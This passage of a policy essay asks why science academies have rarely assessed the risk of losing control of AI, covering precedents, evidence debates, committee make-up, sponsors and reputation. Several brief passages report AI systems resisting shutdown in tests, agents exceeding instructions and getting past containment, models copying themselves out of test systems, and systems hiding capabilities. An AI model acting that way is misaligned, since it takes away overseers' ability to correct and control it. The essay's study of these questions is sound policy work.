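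In 2003, Congress asked the US academies whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible. In Drexler's version, machines would build products by placing molecules one at a time. The National Research Council answered in *A Matter of Size* (2006) that scientists could calculate what such systems might do in theory but could not reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient they would become. It recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experiments. The committee did not endorse the technology or call it impossible. An academy could give a similar answer about loss of control if it thought the evidence was too weak to estimate a probability.

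Mirror-image bacteria are a more recent case. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, which could then spread widely and cause lethal infections. They thought nobody was likely to be able to make one for at least a decade, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

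That warning came from individual scientists, several of whom belong to academies, rather than from an academy. It still shows that eminent scientists will recommend giving up a line of research because of an organism that has never existed. They could defend the recommendation with a long technical analysis based on what immunologists already know about how the body detects bacteria.

### How loss of control differs

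The precedents suggest that academies will assess dangers that have never occurred, but they seem to want an account of how the danger would arise that specialists can check against established science. For nuclear winter, physicists could calculate how much sunlight a given amount of smoke would block. Nobody can make a similar calculation of what an AI system will do when it becomes more capable than the people supervising it.

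The nuclear committee could also fix a scenario and trace its effects. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that people mostly describe extinction from AI in vague, theoretical terms, without showing step by step how today's systems could come to threaten humanity. Chin therefore maps how six kinds of catastrophe could unfold, including sudden and gradual loss of control. These maps help people see where to intervene, but they do not show how likely each step is.

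AI systems may also respond to what people do about them, for example by behaving well in a test they recognise. Climate models have many faults, but they describe an atmosphere that does not change its behaviour when scientists measure it.

AI is easier to study than nuclear war in one respect. Nobody could start a nuclear war to check the 1985 calculations, but researchers can put an AI system in a simulated company, tell it that its operators are about to shut it down, and count how often it resists in 1,000 attempts. The UN's scientific panel cited tests of this kind. Their main limitation, which the nuclear committee also faced with its atmospheric models, is that results may not hold far outside the range scientists have tested. For example, a system's successor may resist shutdown even though the system itself never did, or the reverse.

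The 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation are evidence that existing systems can exceed their instructions and get past weak containment, but not that people would be unable to regain control of a more capable system.

In 2004 loss of control was more like grey goo, because nobody knew how to build the machine. It is now more like recombinant DNA in 1974, because the technology exists and experts can describe how it might cause harm. They have some relevant experimental evidence but no good estimate of the probability of harm. If Berg's committee had enough evidence to ask for a pause in some experiments, an academy today has enough to write an assessment, though not necessarily to recommend a pause.

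### The dispute over evidence in AI policy

Politicians and researchers have had a similar argument about when governments should regulate AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced AI models and wrote that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had argued that there was little scientific evidence of such models causing mass casualties. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), arguing that estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI are meaningless because there is no past data to check them against.

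Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors took a more moderate view in a 2024 article. They wanted a high standard of evidence for policies that would commit governments heavily, and more research on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for misuse, because an AI system adds little danger by repeating weapon instructions that someone could find in a library. It is less helpful for loss of control, because search engines and libraries cannot act on their own.

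Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is biased. AI companies decide which failures to disclose, and researchers mostly study harms that are easy to measure. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore neglect dangers that are hard to study or have no precedent. They also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used demands for more proof to delay regulation for decades.

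The tobacco comparison has limits. By the mid-1960s, researchers had strong statistical evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the industry was trying to cast doubt on it. There is no similar body of evidence that AI will escape human control. Casper and colleagues also criticise five of Bommasani's co-authors because the article did not disclose their ties to industry. That complaint is fair, but it does not show that the argument for a high standard is wrong.

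Casper and colleagues' most useful suggestion is to apply different standards to different rules. Some rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as a ban on releasing a certain model. Others concern how developers work, such as requirements to register large models, report serious incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. For reporting rules, F in the formula is small.

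An academy's assessment is even less of a burden, since it forces nobody to do anything. An academy may need strong evidence before it recommends banning a model, but the lack of such evidence is a poor reason not to investigate. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an investigation cannot produce a meaningful probability. They may be right, but the 1985 committee did not produce one either, and governments still learned which parts of the problem scientists understood.

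The dispute is also about the role of experts. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence people submit to US agencies consulting on AI rules, distinguishes "issue advocates", who use evidence to support a particular policy, from "honest brokers", who use it to widen the range of options. An academy might fear that any report on loss of control would make it an advocate. It could avoid this by setting out the competing views, including the view that governments should do nothing yet, and what each would imply for policy.

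Waiting for published evidence has another drawback when the technology changes quickly. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) advised policymakers to deal with more urgent problems first. It argued that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. By autumn 2026, AI companies were claiming that their systems could complete research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. A two-year academy study begun when the article was published would still be unfinished.

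The two sides now agree on more than their arguments suggest. Advocates of evidence-based policy, including Bommasani, also want governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect independent researchers. Deciding in advance what evidence would justify what action could help with the remaining disagreement. For example, an academy could recommend that a developer not let a model run unsupervised if the model copies itself out of a sealed test system in more than one of 100 attempts.

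## Does it matter which disciplines sit on the committees?

Academies may have said little about loss of control because they fill their AI committees with people who study how AI is used today. A virologist asked what could go wrong with AI will probably think of viruses, and a labour economist will probably think of jobs. Few members of such a committee would have trained a frontier model or studied whether one might resist its operators, so probably nobody would raise loss of control.

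If the mix of disciplines explains how little academies say about loss of control, committees with more computing experts should say more about it. Four academy reports don't fit that prediction, because the committee made up entirely of computer scientists and engineers was the one that explicitly excluded the subject. A lack of more specific expertise fits better, since almost nobody on the four committees had clearly worked on frontier models or on keeping AI under control. But academy staff choose experts to suit the question, so the lack of such experts is probably more a result of narrow questions than a cause of narrow reports.

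### Who wrote four academy reports

The four reports are the Royal Society's *Science in the Age of AI* and three NASEM consensus studies, on the life sciences, work and safety-critical machine learning. *AI in research* (Chowdhury, 2024) gives only the posts and employers of the Royal Society's working group members. The NASEM reports, including *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (National Academies, 2025), contain full biographies of committee members.

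Each person counts once, under their main field and the first employer the roster lists for them. The last row counts only people whose biography or post shows substantial work on frontier models or on keeping AI systems under human control.

| | AI in science | AI in the life sciences | AI and work | Safety-critical machine learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee members | 9 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 42 |
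| Computing or engineering | 5 | 6 | 3 | 11 | 25 |
| Life sciences or medicine | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Economics, policy or other | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| University or research institute | 6 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 28 |
| Company | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Government, OECD or think tank | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Elected by the academies concerned | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Frontier models or AI control | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

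Some of these choices are debatable. Jens Kuhn, a virologist, works in a government laboratory but counts under "company" because a contractor employs him. The safety-critical total includes Werner Damm, who resigned in July 2024, before the report came out.

Of the 42 members, 25 came from computing and engineering, so the committees had general technical expertise. The scarce expertise is much more specific, and only Heidi Howard, a bioethicist on the life sciences committee, clearly belongs in the last row. According to the National Academies, she leads Google DeepMind's evaluations of large language models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

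Three of her colleagues had weaker links to the subject. Gigi Gronvall took part in research at OpenAI for ten days in 2024. Amarda Shehu represented her university in the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. Alexander Titus had sent the US Senate a statement on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" and co-written a paper about opaque and uncontrollable AI systems. So at least one member had thought about loss of control before joining the committee, whose task did not include it. Howard's expertise did not widen the study much either, because the committee largely left out general-purpose chatbots.

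Biographies also leave things out, so the table undercounts the members who had considered the danger. Thomas Dietterich sat on the safety-critical committee, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, sat on the one about work. In 2015 they had written an article about public fears of AI for *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. They discussed the idea that an AI system might rapidly improve itself beyond human control, and were sceptical of it. Neither man's biography mentions the article.

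### Independence or inside knowledge

Few people outside an AI company see a frontier model before its release, or the full results of the company's tests. The people with this access usually work for the company and often own shares in it. NASEM's conflict-of-interest rules generally keep them off a committee whose findings could affect their employer. So an academy may have to choose between a professor who knows the model mainly from what the company has published and an engineer who ran the tests but could lose money if the report leads to regulation.

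Academies sometimes appoint people from industry rather than professors. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had an employee on each of the four committees. The National Academies (NASEM) allow exceptions to their conflict-of-interest rules, and the front matter of their report on work refers readers to a disclosure of an "unavoidable conflict of interest". The Royal Society says the members of its group also declared potential conflicts.

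The official roster of the life sciences study lists Howard only under University College Cork, while the biographies at the back of the report mention her job at Google DeepMind. She may have taken the job after joining the committee, but a reader who checked only the roster would think that no Google employee had helped write the report.

Nobody on the four committees worked for OpenAI or Anthropic, but academies consulted these companies in other ways. According to the National Academies, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark briefed the committee on work in July 2022 and later reviewed its draft, and another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, was one of 15 people who briefed the safety-critical committee. Dan Hendrycks, whose nonprofit organised the 2023 statement on extinction, spoke to the life sciences committee.

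This arrangement protects independence, but it gives outside experts little power over the content. Kaplan could have explained at length why a model might deceive its testers, and the committee could still have decided that this was outside its scope. A committee member can at least argue for including a point each time the report is redrafted.

The Fellows who wrote to Paul Nurse faced the same choice and put independence first, which meant going without Terence Tao's signature. Tao probably knew more about the models than most signatories did, because he had collaborated with industry. He supported the letter without signing it, so his role was close to that of an academy's expert witness.

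Academies could get more inside knowledge without giving up their rules, because their employment rules cover only current jobs. Someone who left an AI company last year and kept no shares could serve on a committee after disclosing any strong public views. But former employees' knowledge goes out of date quickly, and some may have signed agreements not to discuss what they saw.

It is also unclear which way an employee's interests would bias a report, because an AI company might want to play down a danger to avoid regulation or play it up to make its products seem powerful. In 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, criticised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for his warnings, and The Decoder reported that some people in the field saw such warnings as exaggerated or even strategic. Both men worked for companies building advanced AI, so a committee with one employee from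 each company would have two members with conflicts of interest, who would probably still disagree.

### The age and fields of academy members

Election on a research record favours scientists who have had time to build one. According to his biography in the National Academies report, Jonathan How, an aerospace engineer on the safety-critical committee, joined the National Academy of Engineering in 2021, 28 years after finishing his doctorate. If an academy elected the same number of people every year, all aged 55, and they all lived to 85, its average member would be 70.

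Much of the research behind today's chatbots is recent. Most of them use a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Someone who finished a doctorate that year at 27 would be 36 in 2026 and would turn 55 in 2045. Many such researchers also work for companies, which may never publish some of their best research. An academy that waits for a long public record could therefore elect the people who built today's frontier models two decades too late for them to advise on those models.

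Academies can make exceptions and elect younger members. The Royal Society elected Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in 2018, when he was 41. Older members can also know AI very well, as Geoffrey Hinton does.

Computing is only a small part of what academies cover. The US National Academy of Sciences has 31 membership sections, one of them for computer and information sciences. If that section is of average size, it has fewer than 90 of the roughly 2,700 American members. Many computer scientists belong to the National Academy of Engineering instead, including all three who served on the committee about work. The Royal Society's Fellows also come from across science and engineering.

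An academy's membership probably has little direct effect on its reports, because 32 of the 42 committee members had not been elected by the academies concerned. An academy whose members include no young AI researchers can still invite some to write a report. Membership should matter more for statements by a president or council, which elected scientists control. The Fellows asked Nurse for a statement of this kind. A council of mostly older biologists, chemists and physicists may not have used a frontier model for difficult work, and would have to decide whether to trust the mathematicians who had.

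### A committee of engineers

The safety-critical committee is the best test of whether more computing expertise would have led the academies to say more about catastrophic and loss-of-control AI risk. All 11 members came from computing or engineering, and several had spent their careers making machines safe, but they excluded the wider debate over AI safety from their work.

Their training helps explain why. In the opening chapter of the National Academies report, the committee defined safety risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. Safety engineers try to list every harm a system could cause, estimate the probability and severity of each, and redesign the system until the risk is low enough for society to tolerate. This has worked extremely well for aircraft. At the 2022 accident rate for commercial jets, someone who flew every day would go about 25,000 years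 before a fatal accident.

The method can account for catastrophes, and the committee gave a nuclear meltdown as an example of a rare but severe harm. But the method depends on knowing where and how people will use the system. An engineer can list the ways an aircraft's flight controls might fail between take-off and landing, but nobody can write a similar list for a general-purpose AI system that one customer uses to plan a wedding and another to run a company's computers.

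In the same chapter, the engineers also described people making mistakes in accidents: a passenger accidentally blocks a sensor, and a pilot misses the signs of danger. Loss of control would instead require them to consider a machine that resists its operator's attempts to correct it, which is more like an opponent than a faulty component.

So a committee can be full of computing experts and still lack people who study the relevant danger. This supports the narrower version of the explanation but does not prove it, since the members may have understood the wider debate and thought it irrelevant to their task.

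### Computer scientists on both sides

Adding AI researchers to the committees would not necessarily produce a warning. In September 2024, three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and other leading scientists wrote in an open letter that losing control of AI or using it maliciously could be catastrophic "for all of humanity" (Fortune, 2024). A year earlier, more than 1,370 people had signed a letter stating that AI was not an existential threat (Fortune, 2023). The signatories included company founders and chief executives as well as academics, so their number is weak evidence of how many researchers agreed.

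Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio fear that AI could lead to human extinction, and LeCun rejects such fears. All three are about as expert as anyone, yet an academy that appointed one of them to write a chapter on loss of control could largely predict its conclusion from which one it chose. Surveys of AI researchers have also found wide disagreement about these risks.

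An academy that appointed all three would at least have to deal with the subject. Specialists on opposite sides could explain which experiments might settle their disagreement, while a committee of economists might not know that the specialists disagree. The case for more AI experts is therefore stronger if the aim is an assessment than if it is a warning.

### Why the appeal came from mathematicians

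The 2026 appeal to the Royal Society came from mathematicians, few of whom study AI systems professionally. This suggests that people outside the field will also warn about AI risk. The only mention of existential risk by the UK's four national academies also came from a group covering medicine and the humanities as well as science and engineering.

The mathematicians, however, argued from their own field, where they had watched AI catch up with the experts. Seeing a model overtake experts firsthand may matter more than a degree in computer science. If so, academies could hear similar appeals from chemists or economists once AI does the hardest parts of their work.

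Seeing AI succeed in their own field may not be enough to make scientists appeal to their academies. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures, a problem that biologists had worked on for half a century, but biologists do not appear to have made a comparable appeal. One likely reason is that AlphaFold is a specialised tool. It is easier to imagine a system escaping human control if it can also write computer programs and make plans.

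Even among mathematicians, far more people signed the Fields medallists' letter about harm to their profession than signed the Fellows' letter, as we would expect if the explanation is right.

### The question comes before the experts

The rosters cannot show that members' disciplines shape reports, because a study's question usually determines which disciplines are chosen. When National Academies staff called for nominations for a newer study, *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents*, they sought 12 to 15 experts and based the list of fields on the statement of task. Those fields included microbiology, AI, biosecurity and the development of medicines and vaccines. Almost any committee given that task would write about biological threats, whatever its members' disciplines.

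Horvitz's career helps a little to separate the influence of discipline from that of the question being asked, because his discipline stayed the same while his subject changed with the question. He discussed runaway AI in 2015, when he and Dietterich chose their own subject. He later helped write a report about jobs and spoke to the life sciences committee about AI and biology.

The Royal Society also had a chance to consider wider dangers in its study. According to Chowdhury, the study included two workshops on AI safety in October 2023, but participants looked for safety risks within science at one and tested how people might use AI to produce disinformation at the other. The organisers chose the parts of AI safety that suited a report on research.

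Disciplines may have more influence before a committee exists, when NASEM's boards help work out the statement of task. The Computer Science and Telecommunications Board was involved in all three American studies. Seven of the 11 members listed in the National Academies' safety-critical report worked at universities, and others came from Microsoft Research and the chipmaker Nvidia. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A board member who specialised in loss of control could propose a study of it, but NASEM would still need someone to pay for it.

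## Do the sponsors of studies set the question?

A National Academies study usually starts with a sponsor willing to pay for it. If no government department or foundation wants an assessment of loss of control, the National Academies may never set up a committee on it, however worried their members are. The gap in the academies' reports would then reflect what sponsors chose to fund.

Sponsorship partly explains the American record. Congress asked NASEM about AI and jobs, the White House asked it about AI and biology, and neither question covered loss of control. But NASEM can also pay for a study itself, as it did for a report on climate change in 2025. The Royal Society chooses its own policy subjects, and it has not assessed loss of control either. Sponsorship helps explain why particular reports leave the subject out, but it is a much weaker explanation for why no academy has studied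 it unasked.

### How much NASEM depends on federal money

Federal funding made up nearly half of NASEM's revenue in 2024, according to *Republican Lawmakers Suggest Cutting Off Funding for National Academies* (Zhang, 2026). *Escalating the War on Science* (Legal Planet, 2026), a commentary critical of the Trump administration, puts the share at about 70%. The two figures may cover different years or kinds of income. The federal share of study income is probably higher than the federal share of total revenue, which also includes donations and membership dues. Bruce Alberts, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote in *Science Needs Private Support* that the federal government funds most of the academies' work.

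Much of this money is now less secure. Zhang (2026) reported in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* that the National Research Council, which runs NASEM's studies, lost more than 50 federal contracts in 2025 and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000. Its spending fell from $205 million in 2024 to $189 million in 2025. Spending on direct work, which includes committee meetings and staff pay, fell by 14%, while the money it passes on to outsiders, for example as fellowships, rose by 12%. The fall in total spending therefore understates the decline in the work that produces reports.

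A NASEM spokesperson warned against using the drop in spending to measure the contracts lost, because a federal award often pays for several years of work. The academies' financial problems also began before President Trump returned to office. *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing* (Wadman, 2025) reported deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023.

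The reorganisation that followed may affect which subjects NASEM considers. The council merged its five divisions into two centres and planned to close up to a fifth of its advisory boards, according to *U.S. National Academies adopts new business model to weather a financial storm* (Mervis, 2025). With fewer boards, NASEM would have fewer people who might suggest a study of loss of control and seek funding for it.

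In 2026 the academies also risked losing all their federal money. Republican state attorneys general objected to a chapter on climate science in a reference manual for judges, and 11 members of Congress took up the complaint. On 19 July Trump ordered officials to investigate whether to suspend or debar the academies (Callen and Robbins 2026, *Trump Debarment Threat Calls For Targeted Defense Plan*). Debarment would cut them off from federal grants and contracts, generally for up to three years, and the government could also suspend them for up to 18 months while it decided. Legal Planet could find none of the usual grounds for debarment.

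In *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*, Clark (2026) reported that NASEM gave way on the chapter in August and promised to review how it was produced. The dispute was still going on in late September, according to Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension* (2026).

This could make NASEM slower to start assessing loss of control now, but it cannot explain why NASEM had not done so by the end of 2024. An administration that dislikes one report can threaten funding for hundreds of unrelated ones, so a federal sponsor may have influence over studies it did not pay for.

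### What Congress and the White House asked about AI

In Section 5105 of its defence legislation for 2021, Congress ordered the study of AI and work. The National Academies' statement of task repeats the law's request for a study of the "current and future impact of artificial intelligence on the workforce of the United States". The committee was to review what researchers knew about productivity, job stability and inequality, and to identify open questions and the data needed to answer them. The last sentence of the statement of task is "It will not provide recommendations."

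Loss of control was clearly outside this task. The law was also nearly two years old when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the report came out two years later. Congress chose the subject when few legislators had any reason to ask whether a chatbot might resist its operators. This delay would be a problem even for a sponsor who was very worried about AI, because sponsors have to choose which concerns a study will cover several years before the report appears.

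President Biden requested the biology study later, in his executive order of October 2023. Under the National Academies' statement of task, the committee was to assess "the ways in which artificial intelligence (AI) can increase biosecurity risks" and make recommendations that the government could implement in the near and medium term. Officials from the Defense Department, the National Security Council and the White House science office briefed the committee in June 2024 and, according to the National Academies, asked for a balanced account of benefits and risks. The task therefore covered catastrophe through misuse but not loss of control.

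The White House knew about the risk of losing control of AI. The same executive order defined a class of powerful AI models partly by whether they could enable "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception, and it required companies developing such models to report their safety tests to the government. The White House therefore sought information about this risk from the companies and asked NASEM only about biology.

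That is good evidence that sponsors shape what NASEM writes about, but a committee can also narrow a broad question itself. The biology committee, for example, chose to leave out most uses of general-purpose chatbots.

Sponsors also have less influence once a study is under way. Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and NASEM published the biology report two months later anyway.

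The study of safety-critical machine learning is harder to explain by its sponsor's interests. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest private funders of research on catastrophic AI risk, funded the study, but the study's committee left the wider debate about AI safety out of the report. If sponsors determined the subjects, the report would probably have had a chapter on loss of control.

Open Philanthropy may have wanted exactly that study, since better ways to prove that a car is safe might eventually help with more capable systems. Or it may have suggested a broader study and accepted a narrower one. NASEM does not normally publish its negotiations with sponsors, so outsiders can't see which versions of the question the two sides rejected.

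The same uncertainty applies to government requests. Because the academies help write the question, a narrow one may reflect their own caution as much as the sponsor's interests. An agency might ask whether AI could escape human control, hear from an academy that the evidence is too thin for a consensus study, and settle for a question about cyberattacks. The final statement of task would not show the agency's original interest in loss of control.

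European academies have received narrow questions too. In 2023, the European Commission asked about the "uptake" of AI in science. The question presupposes that scientists should adopt AI and is about how they can do it well.

### Where governments went for an assessment of catastrophe

Governments have paid for assessments of catastrophic AI risk, but from organisations other than the academies. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in its annual defence legislation. The act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to assess threats that could cause human extinction or seriously set back civilisation. The assessment had to cover the next 30 years and include threats from emerging technologies.

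The work went to RAND, a research organisation that advises governments. Its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis and colleagues, 2024) covers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Willis and colleagues considered how AI could make other catastrophes more likely and whether it could leave people unable to determine their own future, which is close to a permanent loss of control.

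Congress requested both the study of AI and work, which covered jobs, and RAND's assessment of what could destroy civilisation, which included AI. Because the two had the same sponsor, comparing them helps show how the sponsor's question affects what a report covers. The comparison is imperfect because RAND already employed people who studied catastrophic AI risk and did not have to follow NASEM's procedures. NASEM might have answered the question about civilisation more cautiously, but it could hardly have left AI out of a study of extinction and emerging technology without giving a reason.

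RAND's selection does not show that officials thought the academies were unsuitable. RAND already ran a research centre for the Department of Homeland Security, so hiring it was easy. Hiring NASEM would not have been much harder. According to the National Academies' *Program Sponsors*, the academies' special legal status lets federal agencies use them without inviting other bids. An agency that thought a full study was too much could have paid for a workshop, a short expert paper or a standing committee, which the academies offer for long-range advice on emerging problems.

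Britain could also have asked its national academy, the Royal Society, to lead the International AI Safety Report, but it chose Yoshua Bengio. It created its own AI Security Institute, whose staff can test models before companies release them. An academy committee would have had to rely mostly on published results and what the companies chose to tell it.

The US government has divided the work similarly. The National Academies note in the biology report that a presidential memorandum of October 2024 assigned the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to test frontier models for dangers such as helping people make biological weapons.

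Recent bills in Congress continue the pattern. A 2025 Senate bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control and "scheming behavior", such as a system hiding what it can do. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the federal government oversight of frontier AI and defines an acceptable level of catastrophic risk mitigation. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have a federal standards body license private organisations to audit the largest developers.

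There is no public sign that Congress or a federal agency has asked NASEM to study loss of control or frontier AI risk more generally. When NASEM described its work on AI safety in September 2026, it mentioned no such request. But a minor request would be easy to miss. The Great American AI draft runs to 269 pages, and Congress ordered the study of AI and work in one section of an enormous defence bill.

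It makes sense to give testing to a government laboratory, because new models appear every few months and a volunteer committee that meets for a year or more cannot keep up. But testing does not replace the work academies do. A laboratory can report that a model copied itself out of a test system in three of 200 attempts. Somebody still has to judge what that implies for more capable models, how far experts agree and what the government should do. NASEM exists to answer questions like these, but nobody appears to have asked it to.

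### The climate report that nobody commissioned

NASEM sometimes starts a study without a sponsor's request. In July 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, on which its power to regulate these gases depended. On 7 August NASEM announced that it would fund its own review of the evidence. It published *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* on 17 September, in time for the EPA's public consultation. The committee concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had become stronger.

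NASEM took about six weeks on the climate report, compared with almost nine months on the biology study, counting from when its sponsors briefed the committee. The climate report disproves the strong version of the sponsor explanation, that NASEM cannot examine a danger unless a sponsor pays. It also shows that NASEM can work much faster than usual when its leaders think a question is urgent.

In his article, Alberts described earlier projects that "no federal agency asked us to do" and appealed for private donations to support more of them.

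A quick study of loss of control would be much harder, though. The climate committee could build on decades of measurements and several large assessments, so it mainly had to check whether the earlier conclusion still held. An AI committee would have no earlier academy conclusion to check, and its members would probably disagree about the basic question. Six weeks might be enough for a short paper on what researchers know and where they disagree, but probably not for a full assessment.

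The EPA's proposal also gave NASEM a specific decision to inform and a deadline. Loss of control had no equivalent in 2023 and 2024, because no agency was about to withdraw a rule that depended on it. The bills now before Congress come closer. A committee could, for example, examine whether anyone can measure the "acceptable" level of catastrophic risk that the FRONTIER Act refers to.

Money was probably not the main obstacle. The National Academy of Sciences had a surplus of $3.6 million in 2025, after it raised members' dues and cut its costs. A $1.5 million study of loss of control would use about two-fifths of that surplus. This is a lot for an organisation that has just lost 200 staff, but NASEM found money for the climate review in the same difficult year. Its leaders evidently thought that review was worth the cost, and they have not made the same choice about AI.

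The political damage may have mattered more than the expense. In September 2025 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, called the decision to fast-track the climate review "a blatant partisan act" and criticised the use of private donations to fund it, Zhang reported. The agency withdrew its finding in February 2026 despite the report. The later campaign for debarment focused on the judges' manual, but NASEM's leaders had learned that a study nobody in government wanted could antagonise people who control NASEM's budget.

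Randy Schekman, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who was chairing another academy study, told Zhang that the leadership had "tried to keep a low profile" to avoid antagonising the administration. He added that staff shortages had also affected privately funded projects. So federal cuts could still affect an AI study even if a foundation paid for all of it.

### What the Royal Society chose to study

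The Royal Society is a useful comparison because it receives a large grant from the British government but does not need a government sponsor for each report. It passes most of the grant on to scientists as fellowships and research funding.

Sponsors do not seem to be the main reason for the gap. If they were, the Society should have written more about loss of control than NASEM has, but it has not done so in any major report. For its 2024 report, the Society chose to study how AI affects scientific research, without any minister steering it away from catastrophic risk.

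The Society's dependence on a large government grant seems a weak explanation of its silence on loss of control. Ministers could reduce the grant if its reports annoyed them, but in 2023 the British government was hosting a summit on the dangers of frontier AI and looking for scientists to write about them. A report on the subject would have pleased ministers more than it annoyed them.

The academies' joint statements give the sponsor explanation some support. The UK academies mentioned existential risk in 2023, and the G7 academies included a sentence about human control in 2024, both in short texts that no sponsor had paid for. Academies therefore raised these dangers when they chose their own words. But they did not follow up with a study, and a sponsor's narrow question cannot be the reason, because there was no sponsor.

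### Would private money be any better?

A foundation could ask NASEM the question that government has not. But private sponsors have their own views, and critics will point them out. In April 2026, for example, Republicans on the House Science Committee complained about the sponsors of an ongoing academy study of extreme weather. Zhang reported that they described the Bezos Earth Fund and the Heising-Simons Foundation as "known for their progressive environmental leanings".

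A study of loss of control would invite the same complaint. Most of the foundations interested in the subject already believe that the danger is serious. If one of them paid for a report that found a substantial risk, sceptics could say it had paid for that conclusion. NASEM's rules would be only a partial defence, because sponsors cannot edit the report but can help to write the question. "How could AI systems escape human control?" presupposes that escape is possible. Changing it to "Under what conditions, if any, could AI systems escape human control?" would let a committee answer that there are none.

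Company money would bring a different problem. Suppose a company that sells access to its models, but never releases them openly, offered $2 million for a study of how criminals misuse open models. The committee could do honest, careful work and produce a useful report, and the company would still get what it wanted without interfering with the findings. The report would be about the company's competitors and would not examine whether the company's own systems might evade control.

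The National Academies know that donors can be a problem. In 2023 they published a workshop summary, *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research*, which includes an overview of the evidence on whether funders influence research. Two private foundations paid for the workshop.

Several sponsors with different interests would be safer than one. NASEM allows this, so a defence agency, a foundation worried about extinction and a foundation that doubts the danger could share the cost and agree on the wording of the question. Each would have a reason to object to a question that favoured the others. But agreeing would take time, and the question might end up so cautious that none of them learned much from the answer. NASEM could avoid the negotiation by using its own funds again, but its leaders would have to defend the choice of subject themselves.

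## Are academies protecting their reputation?

An academy cannot make anyone follow its advice, so its influence depends on people trusting it. Suppose the Royal Society warned that AI could escape human control within ten years, and that didn't happen. Critics could quote the failed warning for decades. If the Society said nothing and a disaster followed, people would probably blame the company that built the system and the government that allowed it. An academy's leaders therefore have a reason to stay quiet, even if some of them privately think the danger is real.

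Nobody appears to have published direct evidence that any academy has said little about AI risk to protect its reputation. The explanation is still plausible. The Royal Society's leaders considered harm to the Society in a 2025 dispute over Elon Musk's fellowship, and research on the US National Academy of Sciences shows how carefully it protects its authority. But academies have accepted controversy on other subjects, and since September 2026 silence about AI may have become a greater risk to their reputations than speaking out.

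### The academy's costs and society's costs

The earlier formula for when to warn was based on harm to society, and in one example it gave a threshold of 1%. An academy that wanted only to protect its reputation would instead count the harm to itself. If a false alarm would do 10 units of damage to its credibility and a missed danger 1 unit, its threshold would be 10/(10 + 1), or about 91%. For any probability between 1% and 91%, the academy would stay silent even though a warning would benefit society.

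These units are invented, and nobody has measured the real damage to reputation. Extinction is the extreme case. Nobody would be left to criticise the academy, so missing the risk would do no reputational damage, which puts the threshold at 100%. Academy leaders have reasons other than reputation to care about extinction.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would be a record of leaders discussing the problem, such as Council minutes that show members rejecting a statement on AI because it could embarrass the Society, or an interview in which a former officer says this happened. It would also help to know if Council members were more worried in private than the Council was in public. For instance, 12 of the 20 members might tell a researcher in confidence that they feared losing control of AI, even though the Council had never mentioned it publicly.

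No such minutes, interviews or survey appear to be public. Benowitz's *Suit Puts Focus On Advisory Panel Consensus-Building* describes a lawsuit that might have forced the National Academy of Sciences to open its committees' proceedings to the public. US academy committees still deliberate in private.

Jon Keating, the Royal Society vice-president who helped convene the October 2026 conference on mathematics, spoke publicly about AI. He said it could bring a golden age of mathematics, and that mathematicians would need to see AI-generated results in full to check them and learn from them, Infobae reported. His remarks don't explain why the Society had not answered the Fellows who called AI an emergency.

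The reputational explanation is therefore an inference from how academies usually behave and what pressures they face. Silence alone is poor evidence of a motive, because an academy that was busy, divided or unconvinced would also be silent.

### How the US academy guards its authority

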